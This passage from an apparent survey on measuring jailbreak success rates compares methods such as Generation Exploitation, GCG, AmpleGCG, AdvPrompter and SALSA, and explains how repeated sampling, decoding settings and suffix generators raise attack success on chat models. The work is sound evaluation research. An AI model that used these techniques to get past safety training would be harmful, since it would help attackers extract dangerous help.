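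Once the search space is fixed, the remaining question is how much extra queries help. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) allowed changes to at most 10% of the words and filtered the synonyms for part of speech, fluency and meaning. On average, this left about 28 possible texts for a film-review sentence and around 10^64 for a full IMDB review. They compared TextFooler with random sampling and with a new best-first search, which returns to texts it passed over earlier when its current path stops looking promising.

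TextFooler did well with small query budgets and then levelled off, while best-first search had the highest success rate after a few hundred queries. TextFooler probably levelled off because it goes through its ranked words once and cannot undo a replacement, so it cannot use any leftover queries. The table shows how often the target model still answered correctly when each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per text.

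| Attack | IMDB reviews | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Random sampling | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% | 50.2% |

On BoolQ, trying allowed texts at random did more damage than TextFooler's search. A comparison at one small budget or in a very loose space would not have shown this. When Ivgi and Berant switched to TextFooler's own constraints and removed the query limit, both TextFooler and best-first search came close to 100%.

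Their results also qualify the steep fall that Morris and colleagues reported. Best-first search, a stronger search than TextFooler's, still changed the model's prediction on nearly half of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, in a search space that passed a human check. In that check, graduate students labelled 96% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. Altered reviews pass this test more easily than one that requires people to agree that the meaning is intact. A classifier's measured robustness to "valid" attacks therefore depends on both the definition of validity and the search.

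Small search budgets can also make a defence look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a document-retrieval model before and after it was trained to resist simple text manipulations. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attack kept 8 texts per step for up to 128 steps than when it kept 16 for up to 512.

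### Ten paraphrases, any of which counts

The question of multiple outputs had come up earlier, with attacks that rewrite whole sentences. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a model to rephrase a sentence to fit a given grammatical template, such as a question or a sentence with a leading clause. They counted an input as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. With ten templates per sentence, this measure is an ASR@10.

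Unlike the word-substitution searches, the paraphraser used no feedback from the classifier. Iyyer and colleagues compared it with an ordinary translation system that paraphrased by translating into Czech and back. They took that system's ten most probable outputs, so both methods started with ten texts. A filter then removed poor paraphrases, which may have left the two methods with unequal numbers.

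| Dataset | Method | Inputs broken | Successful texts that kept the label, by human vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | Templates | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SICK) | Templates | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Sentence pairs (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Templates and back-translation each produced ten texts, but back-translation had fewer distinct chances to succeed because it mostly swapped words and often kept the original sentence structure. Iyyer and colleagues tried a more diverse search for back-translation, but human raters judged that 49% of the results were not paraphrases. The advantage of templates is therefore real at ten texts, though its size at one text is unknown. If all ten paraphrases survived the filter, a broken SST sentence had between one and ten successful texts, and a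 single paraphrase picked at random would have succeeded on between 4.2% and 41.8% of sentences. The later multilingual study did show the size of the set on its graph, where it plotted its generator at 32 queries.

### What carries over to chat models

These studies settled that, for classifiers, two search methods should be compared by running both in the same search space at several query limits and having people check the texts. They did not produce a standard search space, which Ivgi and Berant explicitly left to future work.

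Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why attacks on chat models have no original text to stay close to. An attack on a film review classifier has to keep the altered review close to the original, because the correct label may change if the review becomes a different one. A chat model should refuse to give harmful help however the user phrases the request, so the attack doesn't have to resemble any particular text, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Many automatic judges also score any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

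A partial substitute is to limit how unnatural a prompt may be. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. They rejected prompts containing improbable sequences, using a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. They adapted five attacks to this limit and ran them on ten chat models from 2023 and 2024. The average success rate of the strongest attack, a random search over added tokens, fell from 89% to 82%. GCG's rate fell from 28% to 24%, and PAIR's stayed at 13%.

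Without adaptation, the filter would have blocked most of the random search's and GCG's prompts, so filtering their old outputs would have made both attacks look nearly useless. The drop is much smaller than the one Morris and colleagues found, as expected from a limit that requires plausible text but no particular meaning. Boreiko and colleagues tried several adaptations of each attack and reported the best, which may slightly inflate the adapted rates. They reported the computation each attack used but let each keep its own stopping rule, so the attacks shared a limit on the text but not on the number of tries.

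## 392 sampled answers against one: Generation Exploitation and GCG

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which gets chat models to answer harmful requests by changing only the settings that control how the model picks its next word. They compared it on Llama 2 13B Chat with GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a suffix to add to the request. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The team concluded that their method was more effective, but it had 392 answers per request in which to find a success, whereas GCG had one.

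### Where the 89% and the 31% came from

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the decoding settings determine how the software turns those scores into a choice. The best-known setting is the temperature T:

probability of a token ∝ exp(z / T)

Near T = 0, the model almost always writes the highest-scoring token, so the same request gets the same answer each time. At T = 1 it samples from its unaltered probabilities. At higher temperatures unlikely tokens become common, and the text can become incoherent. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p draws only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

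Huang and colleagues used 49 combinations of these settings, with temperatures up to 1, and drew eight answers under each. A scoring model rated the 392 answers, and a fine-tuned BERT classifier judged whether the highest-rated one succeeded. The researchers had trained both models in the same way on different samples of the same kind of data. GCG ran under one fixed setting. It refined a suffix for 500 steps, and the classifier judged a single answer to the request with the final suffix attached.

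Chouldechova and colleagues write out what each rate estimates. Let x be a request drawn at random from the population that the test represents, and let J be 1 if the judge passes an answer and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation:

α(GCG) = Pr[ J(answer to x with suffix 500) = 1 ]

α(GE) = Pr[ J(answer j to x under setting φ) = 1 for at least one of 49 settings φ and 8 draws j ]

The first is an ASR@1, because nobody selects the answer by its result. The second is an ASR@392, if we simplify the test slightly and assume that the judge sees all 392 answers. In the actual test, a scoring model passed only one answer to the judge and could have overlooked a success, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly.

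Generation Exploitation also had fewer than 392 distinct chances. One of its settings was top-k sampling with k = 1, which always picks the most probable token, so all eight answers should be identical. Some settings duplicated each other. For example, top-p sampling with p = 1 at a temperature of 1 is the same as ordinary sampling at that temperature.

Even so, a rate of 89% over that many answers requires very little of each one. If every request had the same chance p per answer and the answers were independent, then

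1 − (1 − p)^392 = 0.89

gives a p of about 0.56%, or one answer in 178. GCG's single answer succeeded 55 times as often as that. Real requests differ widely in difficulty, so 0.56% is not an estimate of how Generation Exploitation performed on one answer. It shows how weak an attack could be and still score 89%.

### Comparable estimands and accurate measurement

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survived for three years, against 40% of those on standard care, this would be good evidence that the treatment prolongs life, given enough patients. But if the researchers reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for standard care, the new treatment would have an advantage even if both groups had taken the same drug, because survival can only fall over time.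 Enrolling more patients would not remove that advantage.

Unlike survival, which can only fall over time, attack success can only rise as attempts are added, but the mismatch is the same. A trial that recorded dates of death could easily correct the mistake by calculating the two-year rate for both groups. A jailbreak study can make the equivalent correction only if it kept every answer and every verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found the available logs insufficient for this and ran their own experiments.

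They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two estimands to be comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires each measured rate to estimate its own estimand accurately. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG fails the first condition, and would fail it even with a perfect judge and perfectly chosen requests.

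To define an estimand, testers have to specify a threat model: what counts as success, which population of requests matters, and what the attacker knows and may do. They also need a rule for combining several attempts into one result per request. The judge and the test requests are only stand-ins for the success criterion and the population. A criterion can be precise without being useful; for example, testers could define a harmful answer as any that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error.

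The paper therefore recommends that testers define what they are measuring and compare only estimands that bear on their claim. It also recommends checking that complying with each test request would be harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Even in a standardised experiment, the same judge can be reliable on one model's answers but not on another's, and these unequal errors can create an apparent difference where none exists.

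An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, argued that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time". The later paper instead sets out when they can be compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises the argument as qualitative because it neither measures the gap in the evidence nor identifies where more data would close it. For repeated sampling, though, the team's own experiments show roughly how large the problem is, because they measured success with one answer and with many under the same settings.

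### Forty-nine answers under every setting

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using the 100 requests from Huang and colleagues' MaliciousInstruct. They drew 49 answers per request under each setting instead of the original eight, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. That made 51 settings and 249,900 answers per model, enough to calculate ASR@1 and ASR@49 for each setting.

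On the 13-billion-parameter model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose as the temperature, k or p increased. The flat ASR@1 partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make a model more vulnerable, meaning that a single answer is more likely to be harmful. The claim fits the smaller model better, since its ASR@1 rose more noticeably with temperature.

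How can the average stay the same while ASR@49 climbs? The table gives three hypothetical cases with 100 requests each.

| Variety in the answers | Chance of success per answer | ASR@1 | ASR@49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% on 20 requests, 0% on 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Some | 84% on 20 requests, 8% on 40, 0% on 40 | 20% | 59% |
| Much | 60% on 20 requests, 10% on 80 | 20% | 99.5% |

If the model gives the same answer every time, each request either always succeeds or never does, and further attempts change nothing. At a higher temperature, some requests that always succeeded sometimes fail, and some that always failed sometimes succeed. These changes cancel out in the average success rate, but not in the chance of at least one success over 49 attempts. A request that drops from 100% to 60% per attempt will still almost certainly succeed at least once, while one that rises from zero to 8% will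 do so 98% of the time.

Similarly, as the temperature rose, the measured chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these requests determine ASR@k at large k.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings don't themselves raise the success rate, and that the gain comes from sampling varied answers and counting the attack as successful if any of them succeeds. That is right for someone who gets one answer, but the temperature matters to someone who can ask 49 times, because 49 identical answers are no more likely to include a success than one.

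The replication also suggests how the original comparison might have looked if each method had produced one answer. GCG scored 31%, and an unmodified request scored about 20% under most settings. This order is the reverse of the published one, but it is only suggestive because the figures come from separate experiments.

### Repeating the unmodified request

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, a new attack should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition on the 160 requests from *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks. They sent each request, unmodified, to Llama 2 Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as a successful jailbreak.

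The strongest of the 17 attacks on Llama 2 was LAA, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix. Its rate was 88%, and most of the other attacks scored below 60%. On these figures, an attacker with no technique would do nearly as well as LAA and better than most of the other attacks.

The difference between 83% and 88% doesn't mean much, however, because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, while Chu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo label each answer on three aspects. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't be compared directly, but they expect the two judges to agree on most answers.

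An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. They sent 50 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat 100 times each. The success rate was 80% when judged by the Generation Exploitation classifier, 50% by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and 100% by a simple check for refusal phrases. Neither of the other two judges is GPT-4-Turbo, but changing the judge can clearly move the success rate by far more than five points.

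The model may also differ. Chu and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues name the same version in their main text, but their appendix mentions the 13-billion-parameter version for these requests.

The table sets the result for repeated requests beside three of the rates that Chu and colleagues reported for the same 160 requests.

| Attack on Llama 2 Chat | Tries per request | Judge | Success rate |
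|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 1 answer | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GCG | 500 search steps | GPT-4 | 56% |
| LAA | Up to 50 changes to the prompt | GPT-4 | 88% |
| Unmodified request at temperature 2.0 | 50 answers | Generation Exploitation classifier | 83% |

LAA scored 57 points more than a plain request, and GCG scored 25 points more. The plain request was tried only once, so neither gap measures an advantage over repeating it. The table's only figure for repeated requests, 83%, comes from a different judge.

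Chouldechova and colleagues describe all 17 rates as the best of about 50 tries. According to *JailbreakRadar*, that is strictly true only of Generation Exploitation, one of the 17 methods. The others got one answer per attack prompt. Methods that improve their prompts step by step could make up to 50 changes, but a fixed template had only one version to try. The 17 methods therefore also differed in how many attempts they got, which put fixed templates at the greatest disadvantage.

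Many of the 160 requests are also hardly harmful, so getting an answer by sampling repeatedly is weaker evidence of a vulnerability. Some ask for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. The mildness of many requests helps explain why Llama 2 answered 31% of the set on the first try.

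The extreme temperature is also a problem. Huang and colleagues had found that their classifier passed some answers that contained only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown word, and they filtered these out. At a temperature of 2.0, other kinds of nonsense become more likely, and with 50 answers the classifier has 50 chances to make a mistake.

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues avoids both problems to some extent. They took their requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. With a single answer per request, all three judges gave Llama 2 a success rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, even the strictest judge passed half of the requests. One author read the answers and, using informal criteria, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the answers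 that other judges had passed were incoherent strings of words related to the request. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase is real, but 42% is far above zero, and the experiment used neither an attack nor an unusual setting.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any new attack scored on the best of k tries should have to beat k repetitions of the unmodified request. For a harder test, they suggest randomly changing the request's wording each time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified requests with the same settings and number of answers as the attack, and also reporting how often they succeed with a single answer. The first baseline separates the attack's effect from that of extra tries, and comparing it with the single-answer result shows how much the extra tries achieve by themselves.

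### If the attacker can retry

ASR@392 is still a reasonable measure, because a person who has downloaded Llama 2 can ask it the same question 392 times and needs only one useful answer. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) defends counting an attack as successful if any sample is harmful, on the grounds that safety tests should measure what a model can produce, which a single answer may not reveal. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* also accepts repeated attempts as a valid threat model, since attackers often get several tries.

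An attacker has to find the successful answer among 392, which could be a serious obstacle if it meant reading them all. Generation Exploitation avoids this by using a scoring model to pick one answer automatically. The difference between the model's choice and the judge's is small, which suggests that an attacker would lose little by relying on the model.

Maple and colleagues discuss a related objection, that papers should report the best case because it represents what an attacker can do. They call this the strongest argument against their own proposals, and they would keep reporting the best case. But they reply that a best-case figure alone cannot distinguish an attack that works consistently from one that works only after a long search. The 89% for Generation Exploitation has the same limitation, since it is consistent with an attack that succeeds on every second answer and with one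 that succeeds on one answer in 178.

The objection supports measuring success over many attempts, but not allowing only one method those attempts. An attacker willing to sample 392 answers could also make 392 attempts with GCG. GCG's 500 steps produce 500 suffixes, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of them and counting a success if any works, but they don't report a result. If the 392 included the final suffix, the success rate could be anywhere from GCG's existing 31% to 100%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures which method is better for an attacker who retries.

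Testing the suffixes would not make the comparison completely even. Consecutive suffixes can be identical or nearly identical, so GCG, too, could have fewer than 392 distinct chances, and the early suffixes have had little optimisation. A tester could instead attach the final suffix to the request and draw eight answers under each of the 49 settings. The two methods would then differ only in the suffix, so any gain over Generation Exploitation would be due to GCG's search. Neither test would account for the computation used in that search, which is far more than generating the answers takes.

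The ranking can also depend on how many attempts each method is allowed, even when all get the same number. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model. One of them, TAP, uses a second language model to refine several lines of attack at once, while another makes random changes to the request. With five calls per request to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate, 60.5% to 43.5%, but with 100 calls the random changes led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

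He and colleagues argue that the limit on attempts should reflect the attacker's access. On a hosted model, rate limits and account bans may make 392 attempts at the same harmful request unrealistic. Those restrictions don't apply to someone running Llama 2 on their own computer, who could make 392 attempts with either Generation Exploitation or GCG without anyone noticing.

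## Generators that write many attack prompts per request: AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter

GCG tries thousands of suffixes during its search but returns only one. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed testing the others too, and Liao and Sun (2024) had already done something similar in *AmpleGCG*. When Liao and Sun also tested the suffixes GCG normally discards, its success rate on 30 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat rose from 20% to 77%. They then trained a language model on successful suffixes so that it could write hundreds of new ones for any request in seconds.

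### Why the suffix with the lowest loss can fail

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer with a fixed, agreeable sentence. Its loss measures how improbable the model finds each token of that sentence:

loss = −log P(token 1) − log P(token 2) − …

GCG calculates each term as if the model had already written all the earlier tokens. In a real answer, the model has to write the first token itself. If it starts with an apology, it usually goes on to refuse, no matter how probable the rest of the agreeable sentence would have been.

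Liao and Sun found this pattern when they examined low-loss suffixes that had failed. The later tokens were close to the model's first choice, but the first token was not. Hypothetical figures for a 20-token sentence show how the wrong suffix can win:

| Suffix | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Loss | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 99% | 3.2 | Refusal |
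| B | 60% | 80% | 4.8 | Compliance |

GCG would return A. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not fix the problem, so Liao and Sun kept and tested every candidate.

AmpleGCG did this for two versions of GCG. One searches for a new suffix for each request and tries 256 candidates at every step. The other searches for a universal suffix that works on many requests, and for this version AmpleGCG kept only the best candidate from each step to save time and memory. Vicuna-7B, the second target, has much weaker safety training than Llama 2 Chat.

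| Target | GCG version | Success, returned suffix only | Success, all kept suffixes | Distinct successes per successful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | One search per request | 20% | 77% | 12,321 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Universal | 23% | 83% | 129 |
| Vicuna-7B | One search per request | 93% | 100% | 46,205 |
| Vicuna-7B | Universal | 93% | 100% | 83 |

### The gain from more candidates and the gain from training

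The generator, AmpleGCG, is a Llama 2 model that Liao and Sun trained on 318 requests, with up to 200 successful suffixes for each. It writes suffixes using diverse beam search, as did the classifier attack that kept one of 32 rewrites. The table shows results for 100 new requests to Llama 2 Chat.

| Method | Suffixes tested per request | Success rate | Distinct successes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
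| Universal GCG, returned suffix | 1 | 39% | 1 |
| Universal GCG, kept suffixes | 257 | 94% | 30.1 |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 4.5 |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 6.9 |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 11.0 |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 11.9 |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 99% | 18.3 |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 |

Keeping 257 suffixes instead of one raised GCG's success rate by 55 points, to 94%. Training a generator added five more points at the same number of suffixes, out of a possible six. GCG left more room for improvement on MaliciousInstruct, whose requests differ more from the training data. GCG's success rate there rose from 39% with one suffix to 80% with 257, and AmpleGCG reached 99% with 200. Keeping more suffixes still accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on that dataset.

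AmpleGCG's individual suffixes were weaker than GCG's. About 12% of GCG's 257 suffixes worked on a typical request that it broke, compared with 5% of AmpleGCG's. But AmpleGCG's successes were spread over more requests. Liao and Sun do not report AmpleGCG's success rate with one suffix, but these counts suggest about 5% for a suffix picked at random, far below the 39% for GCG's returned suffix. That 39% is also more than three times the rate for a random pick from GCG's own set, so choosing a suffix by its loss still helps an attacker who gets only one attempt.

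GCG with a separate search per request succeeded on only 1% of the requests in this test with the returned suffix, and on 16% with about 192,000 kept suffixes. But Liao and Sun had chosen 56 of the 100 requests because this version had failed on them even with all its candidates, so it could not have scored above 44%.

Some of AmpleGCG's successes were also false. A follow-up paper, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024), rescored AmpleGCG with a second, stricter judge and counted a success only if both judges agreed. It also tested an improved generator trained on about a hundred times as many suffixes.

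| Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG, one judge | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% | 97% |

The gain from training is easier to see with both judges. The new generator needed 100 suffixes to match what the old one achieved with 200.

### AdvPrompter with one attempt and with ten

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write readable suffixes instead of GCG's easily filtered gibberish. Training alternates between searching for plausible text suffixes that lower the loss and teaching the model to imitate them. The search uses the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. The loss weights the t-th token of the answer by 1/t, because the opening of an answer largely determines the rest.

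Unlike most studies of generators, this one also reports ASR@1 and ASR@10 for the main rivals, universal GCG and universal AutoDAN. This AutoDAN builds a readable suffix token by token and is different from the method of the same name that Liao and Sun compared with AmpleGCG. Each table cell shows the success rate on new AdvBench requests with one attempt, then with ten.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
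|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33% → 88% | 37% → 83% | 63% → 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | 20% → 68% | 29% → 81% | 23% → 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% → 96% | 46% → 99% | 52% → 87% |
| Falcon-7B | 79% → 98% | 59% → 90% | 61% → 90% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1% → 8% | 1% → 2% | 1% → 2% |
| Pythia-12B | 80% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 96% → 100% |

On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter was the worst of the three methods with one attempt and the best with ten. AutoDAN's first suffix worked on nearly twice as many requests as AdvPrompter's, but nine more raised its success rate by only 22 percentage points, which suggests that its suffixes often worked on the same requests. On Mistral-7B, GCG ranked last with one attempt and first with ten. A second version of AdvPrompter, which started from suffixes optimised against Vicuna-13B, did much better on Llama 2 Chat, succeeding on 13% of requests with one attempt and 46% with ten.

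The paper also includes versions of GCG and AutoDAN that search separately for each request. They could only be run on the training requests and got one attempt at each. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 99% of those requests, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 57% with one suffix and 93% with ten. But GCG had already run a full search against the target before its one attempt.

Paulus and colleagues defend using ten attempts by pointing to the time each one takes. AdvPrompter writes another suffix in a second or two, while GCG and AutoDAN have to repeat a search that takes 20 minutes or more. This argument is strong against the versions that search for each request, but weaker against universal suffixes, which take about six hours each to find and can then be reused for any number of requests. Finding ten would take about 60 hours but would only have to be done once. AdvPrompter also needs training,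 which took about 16 hours on two graphics cards for a target of this size.

The rankings at one attempt also depend on the judge. The table above uses a keyword check for refusals. When Paulus and colleagues rescored the Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B results with a stricter GPT-4 judge, GCG moved from last place to first at one attempt on Mistral-7B, with 41% against AdvPrompter's 35% and AutoDAN's 23%. They reported that the order of the methods stayed the same, which is true at ten attempts.

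Paulus and colleagues found that a plain Llama 2 model, with no training in writing attacks, also succeeded more often as it wrote more suffixes. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) built *LIAR* on the same idea. It samples suffixes from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and reaches success rates comparable to AdvPrompter's without any training. They note that LIAR is fast enough to make ten times as many attempts. But generating suffixes is only part of the computation, because the target model still has to answer every prompt. To measure what training adds, a study should therefore compare the trained generator with its untrained version at the same number of attempts, much as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeating the unmodified request.

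### What a set of successes is worth

Liao and Sun also count the distinct successful suffixes for each request, which matters to developers who need many examples of a weakness. They compared three ways of generating suffixes from AmpleGCG and found that the method that breaks the most requests does not necessarily find the most suffixes.

| Generation method | Success, 200 suffixes | Distinct successes | Success, 1,000 suffixes | Distinct successes |
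|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | 99% | 11.0 | 100% | 37.7 |
| Ordinary beam search | 94% | 32.0 | 99% | 141.8 |
| Top-p sampling | 91% | 15.1 | 94% | 42.2 |

With 1,000 suffixes, ordinary beam search produced nearly four times as many successful suffixes as diverse beam search but succeeded on slightly fewer requests, probably because it tends to produce near-copies. Top-p sampling produced only 208 different suffixes in 1,000 samples.

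Two suffixes count as "distinct" here if they differ at all. This matters most for GCG, whose candidates within a step differ by a token or two. With 256 candidates per step, the 12,321 successes for a typical Llama 2 request could all come from 49 of the search's 1,000 steps. Fixing whatever made one suffix work might well stop hundreds of others.

Liao and Sun also measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one suffix into another. This average was 28 for GCG's 192,000 suffixes from separate searches, 51 for its 257 universal suffixes and 71 for 257 suffixes from AmpleGCG. The comparison between the two sets of 257 is fair because they are the same size. But AmpleGCG's average was only 48 with 50 suffixes, so comparing diversity scores for sets of different sizes can mislead. The measure also includes suffixes that failed, which can make a set look varied even if all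 its successful suffixes are alike.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) combines success and diversity in one score. It counts two successful attacks as different only if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. For c attempts, it then calculates the share of requests with at least one such success, at least two, and so on up to n, and averages these shares:

score = [ASR(1 success) + ASR(2 different successes) + … + ASR(n different successes)] / n

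With n = 5, a request with ten near-identical successes contributes one fifth of a point, while a request with five different successes contributes a full point. A raw count of successes would rank the first request higher.

A varied set of suffixes also helps when the attacker cannot test them on the real target beforehand. Liao and Sun trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes that worked on four open models, then tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, the single suffix GCG returned succeeded on 12% of 50 requests, and 140 suffixes kept from GCG succeeded on 56%. AmpleGCG reached 92% with 200 suffixes and 98% with 400. On GPT-4, GCG's rates were 0% with the single suffix and 2% with 140, while AmpleGCG's were 6% with 200 and 12% with 400. More suffixes do not always help. When the suffixes came from attacks on Vicuna-7B, neither 88 from GCG nor 100 from AmpleGCG broke Llama 2 Chat on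 any request.

### More successful attacks that look more alike

Training a generator to succeed can make its attacks less varied. Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another while the second learned to resist, as described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker's reward depended only on success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests, and Tava tested them on the original, untrained defender.

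The diversity measure starts with the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. Tava adds up these averages and compares the total with that of the untrained attacker:

attack diversity retention = total distance now / total distance before training

A value of 1 means no diversity was lost, and 0.75 means a quarter was lost. Near-duplicates are attacks on the same request with embedding similarity above 0.95. The table gives the results after 24 updates.

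| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1, before and after | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| ASR@8, before and after | 15% → 100% | 23% → 100% | 19% → 100% |
| Diversity retention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |

ASR@8 reached 100% in all three runs, so it does not show that the attacks had lost more than a third of their diversity. Counting every successful attack would also overstate how many different attacks the attacker had found. If all eight attacks on a request succeed but two are near-copies of a third, the attacker has found at most six different attacks.

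Even six may be too many, because two paraphrases of the same trick can fall below the 0.95 threshold. Automatic labelling of the successful attacks suggests this happened. Fictional or hypothetical framing made up 14% of successes in the first three rounds of training attacks and 63% in the last three.

Part of the measured loss may come from length, because the attacks grew longer in every run and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was higher, at 0.67 to 0.72. The experiment also used only one training setup, so it cannot show whether the loss came from the reward, from training against a changing defender or from something else.

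Success and diversity can increase together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) measured similarity among successful attacks only. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers, which agrees with Tava's result. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

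Redundancy also affects counts for current models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the jailbreaks share techniques, the 63 are not 63 separate weaknesses, and the team accounts for redundant candidates when estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

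### Unequal attempts in newer comparisons

Recent papers on generators often report several set sizes for their own method but still compare its largest set with a rival's single output. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a very small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes. It ignores the request and writes suffixes meant to work on anything. Against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, its success rate depended heavily on how many it wrote:

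| Suffixes per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 35 | 80% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 75 | 92% |
| 100 | 96% |

The paper's main comparison lists the 96% beside 22% for GCG and 9% for AutoDAN, but doesn't state the number of attempts for either. If the 22% comes from one suffix, as GCG's default settings imply, GCG's score with one attempt is more than four times SALSA's. AmpleGCG-Plus scored 99% with 100 suffixes. Kumar and colleagues had similarly compared AmpleGCG-Plus, using 200 suffixes, with GCG and AutoDAN without stating the number of attempts for those two.

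SALSA writes 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, although neither time includes the target model's 100 answers. SALSA also transferred better to GPT-4o, with a success rate of 45% against 22% when each method used 100 suffixes.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) avoids the mismatch by plotting success against the number of different prompts tried, so readers can compare its generator with competing methods at any number of attempts. Its generator was among the most efficient on every target, and its lead was largest on models with added defences.

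Two methods can have the same number of attempts and the same success rate but produce answers of different quality. SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both scored 100% on Mistral-7B with 100 suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam took one successful answer from each method for 20 requests and had four researchers rate them from 1 to 5. SALSA's answers averaged 4.6 for relevance to the request and 4.3 for harmfulness, compared with 3.6 and 3.8 for AmpleGCG-Plus. Many of the AmpleGCG-Plus answers barely addressed the request or gave little usable detail, although the automatic judge had counted them all as successes.

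## Best-of-N sampling and the curve of success against attempts

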